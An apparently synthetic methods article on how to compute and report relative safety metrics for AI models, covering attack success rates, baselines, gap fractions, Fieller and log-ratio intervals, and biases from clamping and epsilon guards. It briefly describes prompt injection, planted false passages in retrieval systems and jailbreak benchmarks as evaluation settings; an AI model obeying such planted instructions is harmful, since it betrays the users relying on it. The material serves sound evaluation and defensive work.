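# Choosing baselines and denominators for relative safety metrics

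## What relative safety metrics are and what they divide by

A relative safety metric divides one measurement of an AI system by another, or by the difference between two others. Developers use such metrics when they report that a filter cut successful attacks by 75%, or that a new training method closed half the gap between a weak model and a strong one. These figures mean little without the baseline, which is the system's measured score without the treatment.

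Suppose 40% of the attacks in a test succeed against an undefended model, and a filter lowers this to 10%. The success rate falls by 30 percentage points, which is a 75% reduction relative to the original 40%. If a different undefended model had started at 15% and ended at the same 10%, its developer could report only a 33% reduction. The two defended systems resist the test equally well, but the first reported reduction is more than twice the second.

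### The measurements that go into the ratio

The percentages in this example are attack success rates (ASR). An ASR is the fraction of attack goals that a human or automated judge counts as achieved, given a stated number of attempts per goal. If testers try to get 200 different forbidden answers from a model and get 80, the ASR is 40%.

The definition of attack success rate has to include the number of attempts. The name suggests a share of attacks, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually report a share of goals, and a tester may try many times for each goal. They calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The denominator also varies in practice. In tests of its browser extension, the AI company Anthropic allowed an adaptive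 attacker 100 attempts per environment and computed the rate as a percentage of attacks. For a later Anthropic model, the trade outlet VentureBeat distinguishes a per-attempt rate from a per-scenario rate, the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked.

A measured rate is an estimate of a true quantity, called the estimand. If a model fails on 80 of 200 test requests, the estimate is 40%, and the estimand might be its failure rate over all harmful requests of that kind. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about patients in general. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other,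 adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid, because the estimands differ. A ratio of attack success rates has the same problem when the defended model faced one attempt per goal and the undefended model faced fifty.

A single benchmark score can be used to estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A baseline is also an estimate, so its sampling error carries over into any score that divides by it.

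Two further terms come from machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set is the data whose content the model should not know, such as the collection of copyrighted books used as an example in *SEPS* (2025). The retain set is the data whose content it should keep, such as other books of a similar kind. Papers define the retain set differently. *SEPS* builds it from neighbouring examples that resemble the forget set, whereas *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) includes all the remaining training data. The latter paper also defines exact unlearning as the result of rerunning the original training procedure on the retain set alone. A model retrained this way may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, by guessing or by inference from related material, so fully successful unlearning need not produce a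 score of zero.

### Three formulas

Let *b* be the baseline score, *t* the score of the treated system, and *c* the ceiling, meaning the score that counts as full success. The three common forms are:

plain ratio = *t* / *b*

relative reduction = 1 − *t* / *b* = (*b* − *t*) / *b*

gap fraction = (*t* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

The plain ratio is the share of the problem that remains, and the relative reduction is the share removed. Researchers mostly use the gap fraction where higher scores are better. For example, if a weak model scores 50% on a task, a strong model scores 90%, and a new training method raises the weak model's score to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap, since (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

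Medical statisticians often also report an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of rates. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). An attack success rate of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, and a rate of 10% to odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. Dividing the odds with the filter by the baseline odds gives an odds ratio of about 0.17. This is lower than the plain ratio of 0.25, so a reader who mistook it for the share of successful attacks remaining would overestimate the filter's effect.

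| Measure | From 40% to 10% | From 15% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 30 points | 5 points |
| Plain ratio | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 33% |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The relative reduction is a special case of the gap fraction. Setting the ceiling *c* to zero, so that full success means no harm at all, gives (*t* − *b*) / (0 − *b*), which is (*b* − *t*) / *b*. The formula still works even though this "ceiling" lies below the baseline. Anyone who reports a relative reduction has therefore chosen a ceiling of zero, usually without saying so.

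Zero is not always the right best case to measure a reduction against. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) measures how often a drone swarm that relies on a language model carries out exactly the assignment an attacker wanted. The defence lowered that rate from 0.066 to 0.001. A scheduler choosing at random would match the attacker's assignment at a rate of 0.000125. The defence removed 98.7% of the attacker's control if this chance rate is the best case, and 98.5% if zero is. The difference is small because chance is so close to zero. The choice matters much more on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%. A model whose score on hazardous questions falls from 60% to 30% shows a relative reduction of 50%, but it has lost 86% of what it scored above chance.

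A relative reduction also differs from the share of attacks that a defence prevented, because that share leaves out any new failures the defence causes. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested defences for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, into which an attacker has planted false passages. They ran the same 100 questions with and without each defence. Without one, 60 answers contained the attacker's chosen falsehood. A defence called TrustRAG removed it from 20 of these answers, so the share prevented was a third, but 20 other answers that had been clean now contained it. The total stayed at 60, so the relative reduction was zero. The labels came from simple text matching, which also flags an answer that mentions the falsehood in order to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only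 6 of the new failures, so the defence did some good, but the share prevented still leaves out those 6 failures.

### Why divide at all

One reason to use relative scores is that models start at different rates. A five-point fall is a small change for a model that began at 40% and a large one for a model that began at 6%. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that ratios are also easy to put into words, such as by saying that one rate is twice another.

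A stronger reason comes from medicine, where relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones across groups with different baseline risks, according to the reporting guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. A relative result from one population therefore applies better to another. If defences worked like this, a filter that cut attack success from 40% to 10% would cut a 15% success rate to about 4%. However, the evidence comes from medical treatments, and attacks that get through a well-trained model may be the kind that a filter also misses.

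Relative scores also let researchers combine benchmarks that use different scales. Suppose one benchmark reports attack success as a percentage and another has judges rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Researchers can't sensibly average a fall from 40% to 10% with a fall from 4 to 2. As gap fractions, with ceilings of 0% and 1, the two results are 75% and 67%, which average 71%. That average treats full success on either benchmark as worth the same. It also depends on using the bottom of the rating scale as the ceiling. A relative reduction on the second benchmark would be 1 − 2/4, or 50%, but only because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0.

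Dividing removes information about the size of the problem. *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care* describes a statin trial in which 7.9% of the control group and 5.5% of the treated group had a heart attack within five years. The relative reduction is 30% and the absolute reduction is 2.4 percentage points, and both doctors and patients find the relative figure more impressive. The exaggeration is worst for rare events. A fall from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 is a 75% reduction, and so is a fall from 40% to 10%. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance for randomised trials, recommends reporting both kinds of effect for any yes-or-no outcome. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of published trials reported both.

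### Counting failures or counting successes

A ratio also depends on whether the same results are counted as successes or failures. If a model's attack success rate falls from 2% to 1%, its failure rate has dropped by 50%. If every failed attack ends in a refusal, its refusal rate has risen from 98% to 99%, a relative gain of about 1%. This is the complement effect, and AI developers publish both kinds of number. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reports prompt injection results for its GPT-5.5 model as a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic publishes attack success rates.

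Comparing miss rates instead of detection rates can change the verdict. Watson and colleagues study whether medical AI works equally well for different groups of patients. In their demonstration, they count performance as equivalent when the ratio between two groups is between 0.80 and 1.25. If a model detects 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which is within the margin. But the ratio of its miss rates, 25% and 10%, is 2.5, which is far outside it.

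It can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives automated scores for an older and a newer version of GPT-5 on three sets of difficult conversations. Each score is the percentage of responses that complied with OpenAI's guidelines, and the last three columns are calculated from these scores.

| Topic | Compliance before and after | Gain in points | Reduction in failures | Relative gain in compliance |
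|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 27% to 92% | 65 | 89% | 241% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 14 | 61% | 18% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 47 | 94% | 94% |

The model improved most on emotional reliance when measured by the reduction in failures, but most on severe mental health symptoms when measured by compliance or points gained.

Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, worked out when such reversals can happen. They compare, for example, deaths among COVID-19 patients in Italy and Mexico in 2020. Patients in their forties were 8.33 times as likely to die in Mexico as in Italy, and patients in their sixties 2.39 times as likely, which suggests that the younger group lost more by being treated in Mexico. But the younger patients were 7.1% more likely to survive in Italy and the older patients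 19.7% more likely, which suggests the opposite. The risk difference and the odds ratio avoid this problem, because swapping deaths for survivals only changes the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio. They can still disagree with each other, and in this case the risk difference was larger for the older group while the odds ratio was larger for the younger. Shannin and Brumback proved that if the ratio for deaths and the ratio for survivals agree on which group gains more, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree with them as well. Computing both ratios is therefore an easy check on any ranking of relative scores. Their main advice is to publish the underlying rates.

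### Four choices behind each score

Whoever computes a relative score has to settle four things, and published results often leave some of them unstated.

A relative safety metric needs a baseline. OpenAI estimated that its update cut undesired responses in mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed responses to challenging conversations found a 39% reduction, but compared with GPT-4o, an older model. The conversations and graders also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two figures is due to the baseline. For its browser extension, Anthropic charted attack success for the model alone, with the old safeguards, and with the improved ones, so readers can use either of the first two as the baseline. Some training experiments replace the single baseline and ceiling with a calibration curve built from reference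 models trained on known amounts of data or compute.

The denominator is a separate decision, since even a plain rate has one. *MetaPI* (2026) tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while it works. Because some agents never open the poisoned material, the paper reports two rates. The net rate divides successful attacks by all attacks, while the effective rate leaves out attacks confirmed never to have reached the place where the instructions were hidden. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed and 60 are confirmed never to have reached that place, the net rate is 10% and the effective rate is 25% (10 out of 40). If every attack is left out, the effective rate is undefined because its denominator is zero, which happened in one set of the paper's tests. A relative reduction is also undefined when a model resists every attack without a defence,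 because the success rate it divides by is zero.

The remaining two choices are usually made in the code. Clamping replaces values outside a range, usually 0 to 1, with the nearest end of the range. A filter that raises attack success from 10% to 12% has a relative reduction of −20%, but clamping raises its score to 0, the same as a filter that did nothing. An epsilon guard is a small constant that programmers add to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the guard, a case whose relative score is undefined still produces an ordinary-looking number, which goes into the average with the rest.

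## Statistical theory: dividing by a baseline that is itself an estimate

Random error in a baseline distorts a relative score differently from random error in the treated rate. If testers overestimate the treated rate by 50%, the ratio of the treated rate to the baseline is 50% too high. If they overestimate the baseline by 50%, the ratio is a third too low, but if they underestimate it by 50%, the ratio doubles.

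The usual measure of random error is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and its estimand across repeated tests. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent attacks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Twenty successes in 200 attacks give a rate of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the estimand in 95% of repeated tests. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

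### Bias and extreme values

Suppose an undefended model's true attack success rate is 10% and a filter lowers it to 5%, so half of successful attacks remain. Testers measure the filtered rate exactly, but their small baseline test gives 5% half the time and 15% the other half. These baseline estimates average to the correct 10%, but dividing the filtered rate by them gives 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, which averages to 0.67 instead of 0.5. On average, the filter therefore appears to remove a third of successful attacks instead of half. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If *b* is the estimated baseline, the curve 1/*b* bends upwards, so the average of 1/*b* is greater than 1 divided by the average of *b*.

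When the errors in the two rates are independent, the bias as a fraction of the true ratio is approximately (1 − *p*)/(*np*), where *p* is the true baseline rate and *n* is the number of attacks. With 200 attacks, this is about 0.1% for a baseline of 80% and about 25% for a baseline of 2%. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the bias is the smaller problem in a large test. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but Franz (2007) reports in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, that they do little better in practice than the simple ratio.

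The formula for the bias is an approximation, and it fails when the denominator can come close to zero. If the denominator has normal errors, it will occasionally be so close to zero that the ratio is enormous. As Franz explains, such a ratio has no mean or variance. The extreme case is the ratio of two independent normal variables that both average zero, which follows a Cauchy distribution. Its curve looks like a bell with heavier tails. The mean of 100 Cauchy variables varies as much as a single one, so averaging many such ratios doesn't make the result more precise.

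Gap fractions behave similarly when there is no real gap. Suppose a weak model, a treated model and a strong model all have the same true accuracy, and researchers test each on its own set of 500 questions. The three scores come out in random order, so the treated model's score lies between the other two only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the gap fraction is below 0 or above 1. Its distribution is symmetric around 0.5, because swapping the weak and strong models turns a gap fraction of *x* into 1 − *x*. In about half of such experiments, a useless method would therefore appear to close at least half of the gap.

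Even when the denominator is far from zero, a symmetric "plus or minus" interval doesn't fit a ratio, because the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. Suppose the treated rate is exactly 10% and the baseline is estimated at 20%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 28%. The ratio is 0.5. Dividing by the two ends of the baseline's interval gives 0.83 and 0.36, which are 0.33 above the estimate and 0.14 below it.

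### Fieller's interval

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a solution, published in a series of papers from 1932 to 1954, that avoids dividing until the last step. Let *N* be the measured numerator and *D* the measured denominator, with standard errors *u* and *v*. Let *w* be the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they tend to be too high or too low together. If the true ratio is *r*, then *N* − *rD* is zero on average, and it has ordinary normal errors if *N* and *D* do. Fieller's confidence set contains every *r* for which this difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

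(*N* − *rD*)² ≤ 1.96² (*u*² − 2*rw* + *r*²*v*²)

Solving this quadratic for *r* gives the ends of the interval. When the errors in *N* and *D* are independent, the ends are:

[*N*/*D* ± (1.96/*D*) √((1 − *g*)*u*² + (*N*/*D*)²*v*²)] / (1 − *g*), where *g* = (1.96*v*/*D*)²

The quantity *g* measures the uncertainty in the denominator *D* relative to the size of *D*. If *D* is ten standard errors from zero, *g* is 0.04 and the interval is nearly symmetric. At three standard errors, *g* is 0.43. At 1.96 standard errors, *g* reaches 1 and the interval becomes infinitely wide, because the formula divides by 1 − *g*.

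Fieller's 95% confidence set for the ratio becomes unbounded when the denominator's own 95% interval reaches zero. Tiny positive and negative denominators are then plausible, and dividing by them gives huge ratios of either sign that no finite interval can contain. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) plots the denominator *D* on the horizontal axis and the numerator *N* on the vertical one. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point, and the uncertainty forms an ellipse around that point. Fieller's set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, these lines include vertical and nearly vertical ones.

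If a weak model scores 62%, a strong model 66%, and a treated model 65%, each on 500 independent questions, the gap fraction is 0.03/0.04, and a developer could report that the method closed 75% of the gap. But the 4-point gap has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it is 1.3 standard errors from zero, and *g* is 2.2. The treated model's 3-point gain also has a standard error of 3.0 points. The baseline's error enters both the numerator and the denominator, and the covariance term accounts for this. Since the gain and the gap could both be zero, Fieller's 95% set for the gap fraction contains every number.

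If the treated model had scored 72%, its gain over the baseline would have been clear, but the gap would still have been uncertain. Fieller's set would then contain all values below −3.3 and all values above 1.04. The negative values correspond to the possibility that the "strong" model is worse than the weak one. Von Luxburg and Franz call this the exclusive unbounded case because the set excludes only the values between these two limits.

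To guarantee its stated confidence level, a method for ratios must sometimes give an unbounded set, such as one that contains every number. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method which always produces finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of that level. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by publishing only the ratios with finite Fieller intervals, because the 95% guarantee doesn't hold for ratios selected this way.

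### Simpler intervals and when they work

The delta method treats the ratio as a straight-line function of its numerator and denominator near the measured values. With independent errors, it gives the same interval as Fieller's formula with *g* set to zero. This interval is always symmetric and finite, so by Gleser and Hwang's theorem it cannot be reliable in general.

For two success rates, a better choice is usually the log-ratio interval. It puts a symmetric interval around the logarithm of the ratio and then converts the ends back, so the limits can never be negative. If *x* of *n* attacks succeed with the defence and *y* of *m* without it, Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, give the standard error of the logarithm as:

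√(1/*x* − 1/*n* + 1/*y* − 1/*m*)

In the formula, precision depends much more on the number of successful attacks than on the number attempted. Suppose one defence lowers the number of successes from 4 in 200 to 2 in 200, and another lowers it from 160 in 200 to 80 in 200. Both are 50% reductions. In the first case the standard error is 0.86, and the 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 0.09 to 2.7. The defence may have removed 91% of successful attacks or nearly tripled them. In the second case the standard error is 0.094 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.60.

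| Method | 4/200 to 2/200 | 160/200 to 80/200 | Gap fraction of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | −0.34 to 1.34 | 0.41 to 0.59 | −0.58 to 2.08 |
| Log-ratio | 0.09 to 2.70 | 0.42 to 0.60 | Not suitable |
| Fieller | −0.22 to 17.2 | 0.41 to 0.59 | Every value |

The methods agree when the baseline is large and precise. With only four baseline successes, Fieller's upper limit is 17.2, because the normal approximation allows the baseline rate to be as low as 0.06%. That approximation is poor for rare events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests, and for 4 successes in 200 that interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The log-ratio interval is therefore more sensible here. It is still rough, because its own normal approximation generally requires at least five or ten successes in each group. The log-ratio interval does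 not suit gap fractions, because a measured gap can be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. The analyst draws thousands of new samples from the test results, with replacement, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting ratios as the confidence interval. This handles skewed data well, but it produces finite limits even when the denominator may be zero. With 4 baseline successes in 200, about 2% of the resampled baselines contain no successes, so their ratios are undefined. A variant by Hwang avoids the problem by resampling the standardised difference in Fieller's inequality instead of the ratio.

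Franz compared the methods in simulations with 20 and 500 pairs of measurements. Fieller's and Hwang's intervals contained the true ratio about 95% of the time throughout. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap did as well only when the denominator was clearly different from zero, and Franz recommends them only if it is more than three standard errors from zero. For one published ratio whose denominator was barely significant, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while all the other methods Franz tried gave upper limits below 10.

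A large sample doesn't guarantee that the denominator is far enough from zero. In *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019) simulated a denominator with a true mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The delta method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true ratio, came close to 95% only above 300,000 observations. At that size the denominator is about 5.5 standard errors from zero, so three standard errors is better treated as a minimum. The bootstrap had better coverage than the delta method in these simulations. In genetic simulations with 1,000 and 2,000 subjects, *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* found that the delta method's intervals that missed the true ratio did so mostly on one side, while the misses from Fieller's method were usually balanced.

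For the 4-point gap in the example to be three standard errors from zero, each model would have to answer about 2,600 independent questions. These calculations also assume that the published standard errors are right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If they are understated by that much, a gap that appears to be three standard errors from zero is really only 1.2 to 1.8 away. One cause is treating related questions as independent. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Treating attacks built from a shared template as independent may cause the same problem.

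### When a count is zero

If no attack succeeds against the defended model, the relative reduction is 100% and the log-ratio formula fails because it contains 1/0. The bootstrap fails less visibly because it still produces an interval. If all 200 attacks failed, for example, every resample also contains 200 failures, so the interval for the remaining share runs from 0 to 0. The ordinary standard error of the rate is also zero, which wrongly suggests certainty.

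The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for the rate itself. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so with no successes in 200 attacks, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate that testers need 299 prompts without a harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the same 5% threshold.

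An upper limit of 1.5% can be interpreted as a share of the baseline only if the baseline is also known. Möller and Ahrenfeldt examined medical examples with no events in the treated group and a 10% event rate in the control group. With 0/200 events in the treated group and 20/200 in the control group, the non-Bayesian methods they compared put the upper limit for the share of risk remaining between 0.15 and 0.37. The treatment clearly works, but the "100% reduction" is compatible with up to 37% of the risk remaining. With 0/20 and 2/20, the upper limits range from 1.9 to 5.3, so the same "100% reduction" is compatible with no benefit or even harm.

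Rare harms make relative claims especially hard to test. Kaur considers a model whose harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the difference a developer would need to establish to claim a 50% reduction. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful response is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

When the baseline count is zero, the ratio is undefined no matter how much data is collected on the defended model. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference as one option for such studies. Adding a small number to every cell produces a ratio, but Möller and Ahrenfeldt note that its interval is then sensitive to the number chosen.

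### Testing on the same items

Researchers can often make a denominator more precise at no extra cost by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and if both models face them, that part of the error cancels in the difference. For two scores with standard errors *A* and *B* and a correlation of *k* between the models' results on each question, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

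√(*A*² + *B*² − 2*kAB*)

If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, this halves the variance, as much as doubling the number of questions would. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. In the earlier example, the standard error of the 4-point gap would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 points. The gap would then be 1.9 standard errors from zero, still slightly too close for a finite Fieller interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when researchers also average over repeated answers to each question.

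Pairing also narrows the interval for a ratio. Suppose testers run the same 200 attacks with and without a filter, and the two that succeed with the filter are among the four that succeed without it. A paired version of the log-ratio interval runs from 0.19 to 1.3, compared with 0.09 to 2.7 if the two runs used different attacks. The paired interval still includes 1, the value for no effect. Only two attacks changed outcome, and if the filter made no difference, both changes would favour it a quarter of the time.

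Testers can calculate a paired interval only if they have each model's result on each item. Separate error bars for each model are not enough, because they don't show how often the two models fail on the same items. Developers who publish only total scores therefore prevent others from making the more precise comparison.

### Several methods, one baseline run

A developer who tests five defences will often divide all five results by a single undefended run. Suppose the undefended model's true attack success rate is 8% and each defence halves it, but the baseline run gives 10% by chance. With 200 attacks, that is only about one standard error too high. All five defences will then show reductions of around 60% instead of 50%. The extra ten points come from the shared baseline run, so the agreement among the five results does not confirm the larger figure.

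Error in a shared baseline doesn't affect the ranking of the defences, since every rate is divided by the same number. To compare two defences, researchers can divide one treated rate by the other, which cancels out the baseline. The error matters when they claim a reduction of a particular size or compare it with a result from another paper. It can also make otherwise unrelated scores appear correlated.

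Some researchers treat the shared baseline as if it were exact and include only the treated score's error in the interval. Franz calls this the zero-variance method. In the simulations, its intervals were far too narrow whenever the denominator had a larger relative error than the numerator, even if the denominator was well away from zero. It is better to run more of the attacks on the baseline, because its error enters every comparison. If the results are about equally variable, the best allocation for comparing *k* defences with one baseline gives the baseline √*k* times as many attacks as each defence, so twice as many with four defences.

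The number of comparisons also matters, because the top score among several defences is partly due to luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six language models on 1,497 questions, fitting one statistical model to all their scores to account for the shared questions. The paper recommends correcting for multiple comparisons before claiming that any model is better than another.

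### Whether the baseline measures the right thing

All of these methods describe how far a measured ratio may be from its estimand, but not whether the estimand was worth measuring. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on how testers elicit harmful responses, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as well as on the AI model. Changing any of these testing choices can change the baseline even if the model stays the same.

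The method used to judge responses can change a baseline attack success rate far more than sampling error does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when they judged responses by matching keywords and 2.7% when an AI judge followed stricter scoring instructions. With 200 independent attacks, either rate would have a 95% interval of less than three percentage points on each side. Testing more attacks would narrow both intervals but would not show which rate a defence should be measured against.

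## Simulation and worked cases: clamping, epsilon guards and averaging

A relative score can also go wrong after the measurements are finished. The code may clamp values outside 0 to 1, add a constant to the denominator, or average the results of several tests. Each of these steps can change the size of an effect, and some can reverse its direction.

### Clamping at zero

Programmers usually clamp a score because values outside its range look impossible, but clamping before averaging can bias the result. One example is leakage, the share of the information in the forget set that reaches the final model. Researchers can measure it as a gap fraction that is 0 when the model performs like one that never saw the forget set and 1 when it performs like one trained on all of it. A share can't be negative, so a measured leakage of −0.03 looks like a mistake. If the true leakage is zero, though, random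 error makes about half of the measurements negative. In an average, these offset the measurements that came out too high. Clamping replaces them with zeros, which biases the average upward.

The size of the bias is easy to work out if the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Half of the measurements fall below zero and become 0. The other half keep their values, and the positive half of a normal curve has an average of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The overall average is half of that:

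average after clamping = ½ × σ√(2/π) = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

With noise of 0.05, the average clamped leakage score is therefore 0.02 when nothing has leaked. Clamping also reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.05 to 0.029, which makes the biased average look more precise than the unbiased one would. More runs reduce the standard error but not the bias, so the average of 100 clamped runs is about 0.020 with a standard error of 0.003, almost seven standard errors above zero. Averaging the 100 raw scores first and clamping only the result reduces the bias to 0.002.

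The bias is large only near the limit, as these values for noise of 0.05 show:

| True leakage score | Average after clamping | Standard deviation after clamping |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.049 |

The true score in the top row is negative because it compares performance, and an unlearning method can damage a model so much that it does worse on the forget set than a model that never saw that data. Clamping makes this damage look like a small amount of leakage.

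Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, measured the same bias by simulation. Psychologists often estimate what share of the variation in an outcome is due to the group a participant was in. The formulas that correct this estimate for small samples can give negative values, which researchers commonly report as zero. Okada drew a million samples for each of 18 combinations of effect size, pattern of group averages and sample size. When the true share was 0.010 and the sample had 20 participants, 55% of the estimates were negative. Setting them to zero raised the average estimate to 0.057, almost six times the true value. With 80 participants, the average was still 1.9 times the true value. Okada recommends publishing negative estimates as they are, because replacing them with zero also biases later analyses that combine many studies.

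Discarding negative results biases the average more than clamping them does. *Should a Normal Imputation Model Be Modified to Impute Skewed Variables?* (2017), a paper on filling in missing data, distinguishes rounding negative values up to zero from redrawing them until a positive value appears. A researcher who treated negative leakage scores as failed runs and repeated them would be redrawing. The average would then be 0.80σ, or 0.04 in the leakage example, which is twice the bias from clamping.

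Clamping gives a harmful defence the same score as a useless one, so it can hide harm in an average. Suppose a defence is tested on five categories of attack, and the relative reductions are 60%, 40%, 20%, −50% and −70%. The average is zero, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. After clamping the negative values to zero, the average is 24% and the standard error is 12 points.

An upper limit causes the opposite bias. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) scores an unlearned model by its progress from the original model towards one retrained without the forget set, and clips the score at 1, the retrained model's score. With noise of 0.05, a method exactly as good as retraining would average 0.98. Clipping would also give a method that removes too much the same score as one that matches retraining. Readers can still detect this overshoot from the paper's separate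 privacy measure, whose sign distinguishes too much unlearning from too little.

Clamping is harmless if it affects only the displayed values and the raw values remain available for analysis. Chemists reached this position over tests for substances that should be absent, such as a banned growth promoter in a pig's liver. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *What should be done with results below the detection limit?* (2001) recommends recording negative results as measured, with their uncertainty. A laboratory may edit the figures it sends to a customer, but it should explain the edits and keep the originals. Some later formulas can't accept a negative number. For this reason, *Extending DerSimonian and Laird's methodology to perform network meta‐analyses* sets negative variance estimates to zero, and states that this creates a positive bias.

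### Epsilon guards

With an epsilon guard, the share of successful attacks that remains after a defence is:

remaining share = treated rate / (baseline rate + ε)

Suppose the code adds ε = 1e-8 to the denominator only. If no attack succeeds with or without the defence, the ratio is 0/1e-8 = 0, so the relative reduction is 100%. If the programmer had also added ε to the numerator, the ratio would be 1, meaning no effect. We can't determine from these data which is right, so the score depends entirely on where the programmer put ε.

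If the baseline is zero and 1% of attacks succeed with the defence, the same code returns 0.01 divided by 1e-8, or one million. A single such category raises the average over 100 categories to at least 10,000. Clamping the ratio at 1 would remove the huge value but also make a new weakness look like "no change".

A larger constant keeps the ratio from exploding but distorts ordinary results. With ε = 0.01, a defence that lowers attack success from 2% to 1% has a remaining share of 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, instead of 0.50, so its developer would report a 67% reduction instead of 50%. A useless defence that left the rate at 2% would score 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, and appear to remove a third of successful attacks. On a baseline of 80%, the same constant barely matters, because a fall to 40% gives 0.49 instead of 0.50.

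Epsilon has the same units as the denominator. If the code stores rates as fractions, an epsilon of 0.01 means one percentage point. If it stores them as percentages, 0.01 means a hundredth of a percentage point, and the fall from 2% to 1% gives 1/2.01, or 0.50. Copying the formula with the same epsilon into a project that stores rates in different units can therefore change the results.

A dispute in marine biology shows how much the value substituted for zero can matter. *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification* (Clements, Sundin and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of how acidic seawater affects fish behaviour. It used the logarithm of the ratio of treated to control values, which is undefined if either value is zero, so zeros were replaced with 0.0001. In *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect*, Munday (2022) objected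 that this was far too small for data recorded as percentages, where the smallest non-zero value was 0.56%. If the treated value is 100% and the control value is 0%, the log ratio is 4.6 with 1 in place of the zero, 6.9 with 0.1, and 13.8 with 0.0001. Clements and colleagues also used 0.0001 for data recorded as proportions, where it represents an amount a hundred times larger.

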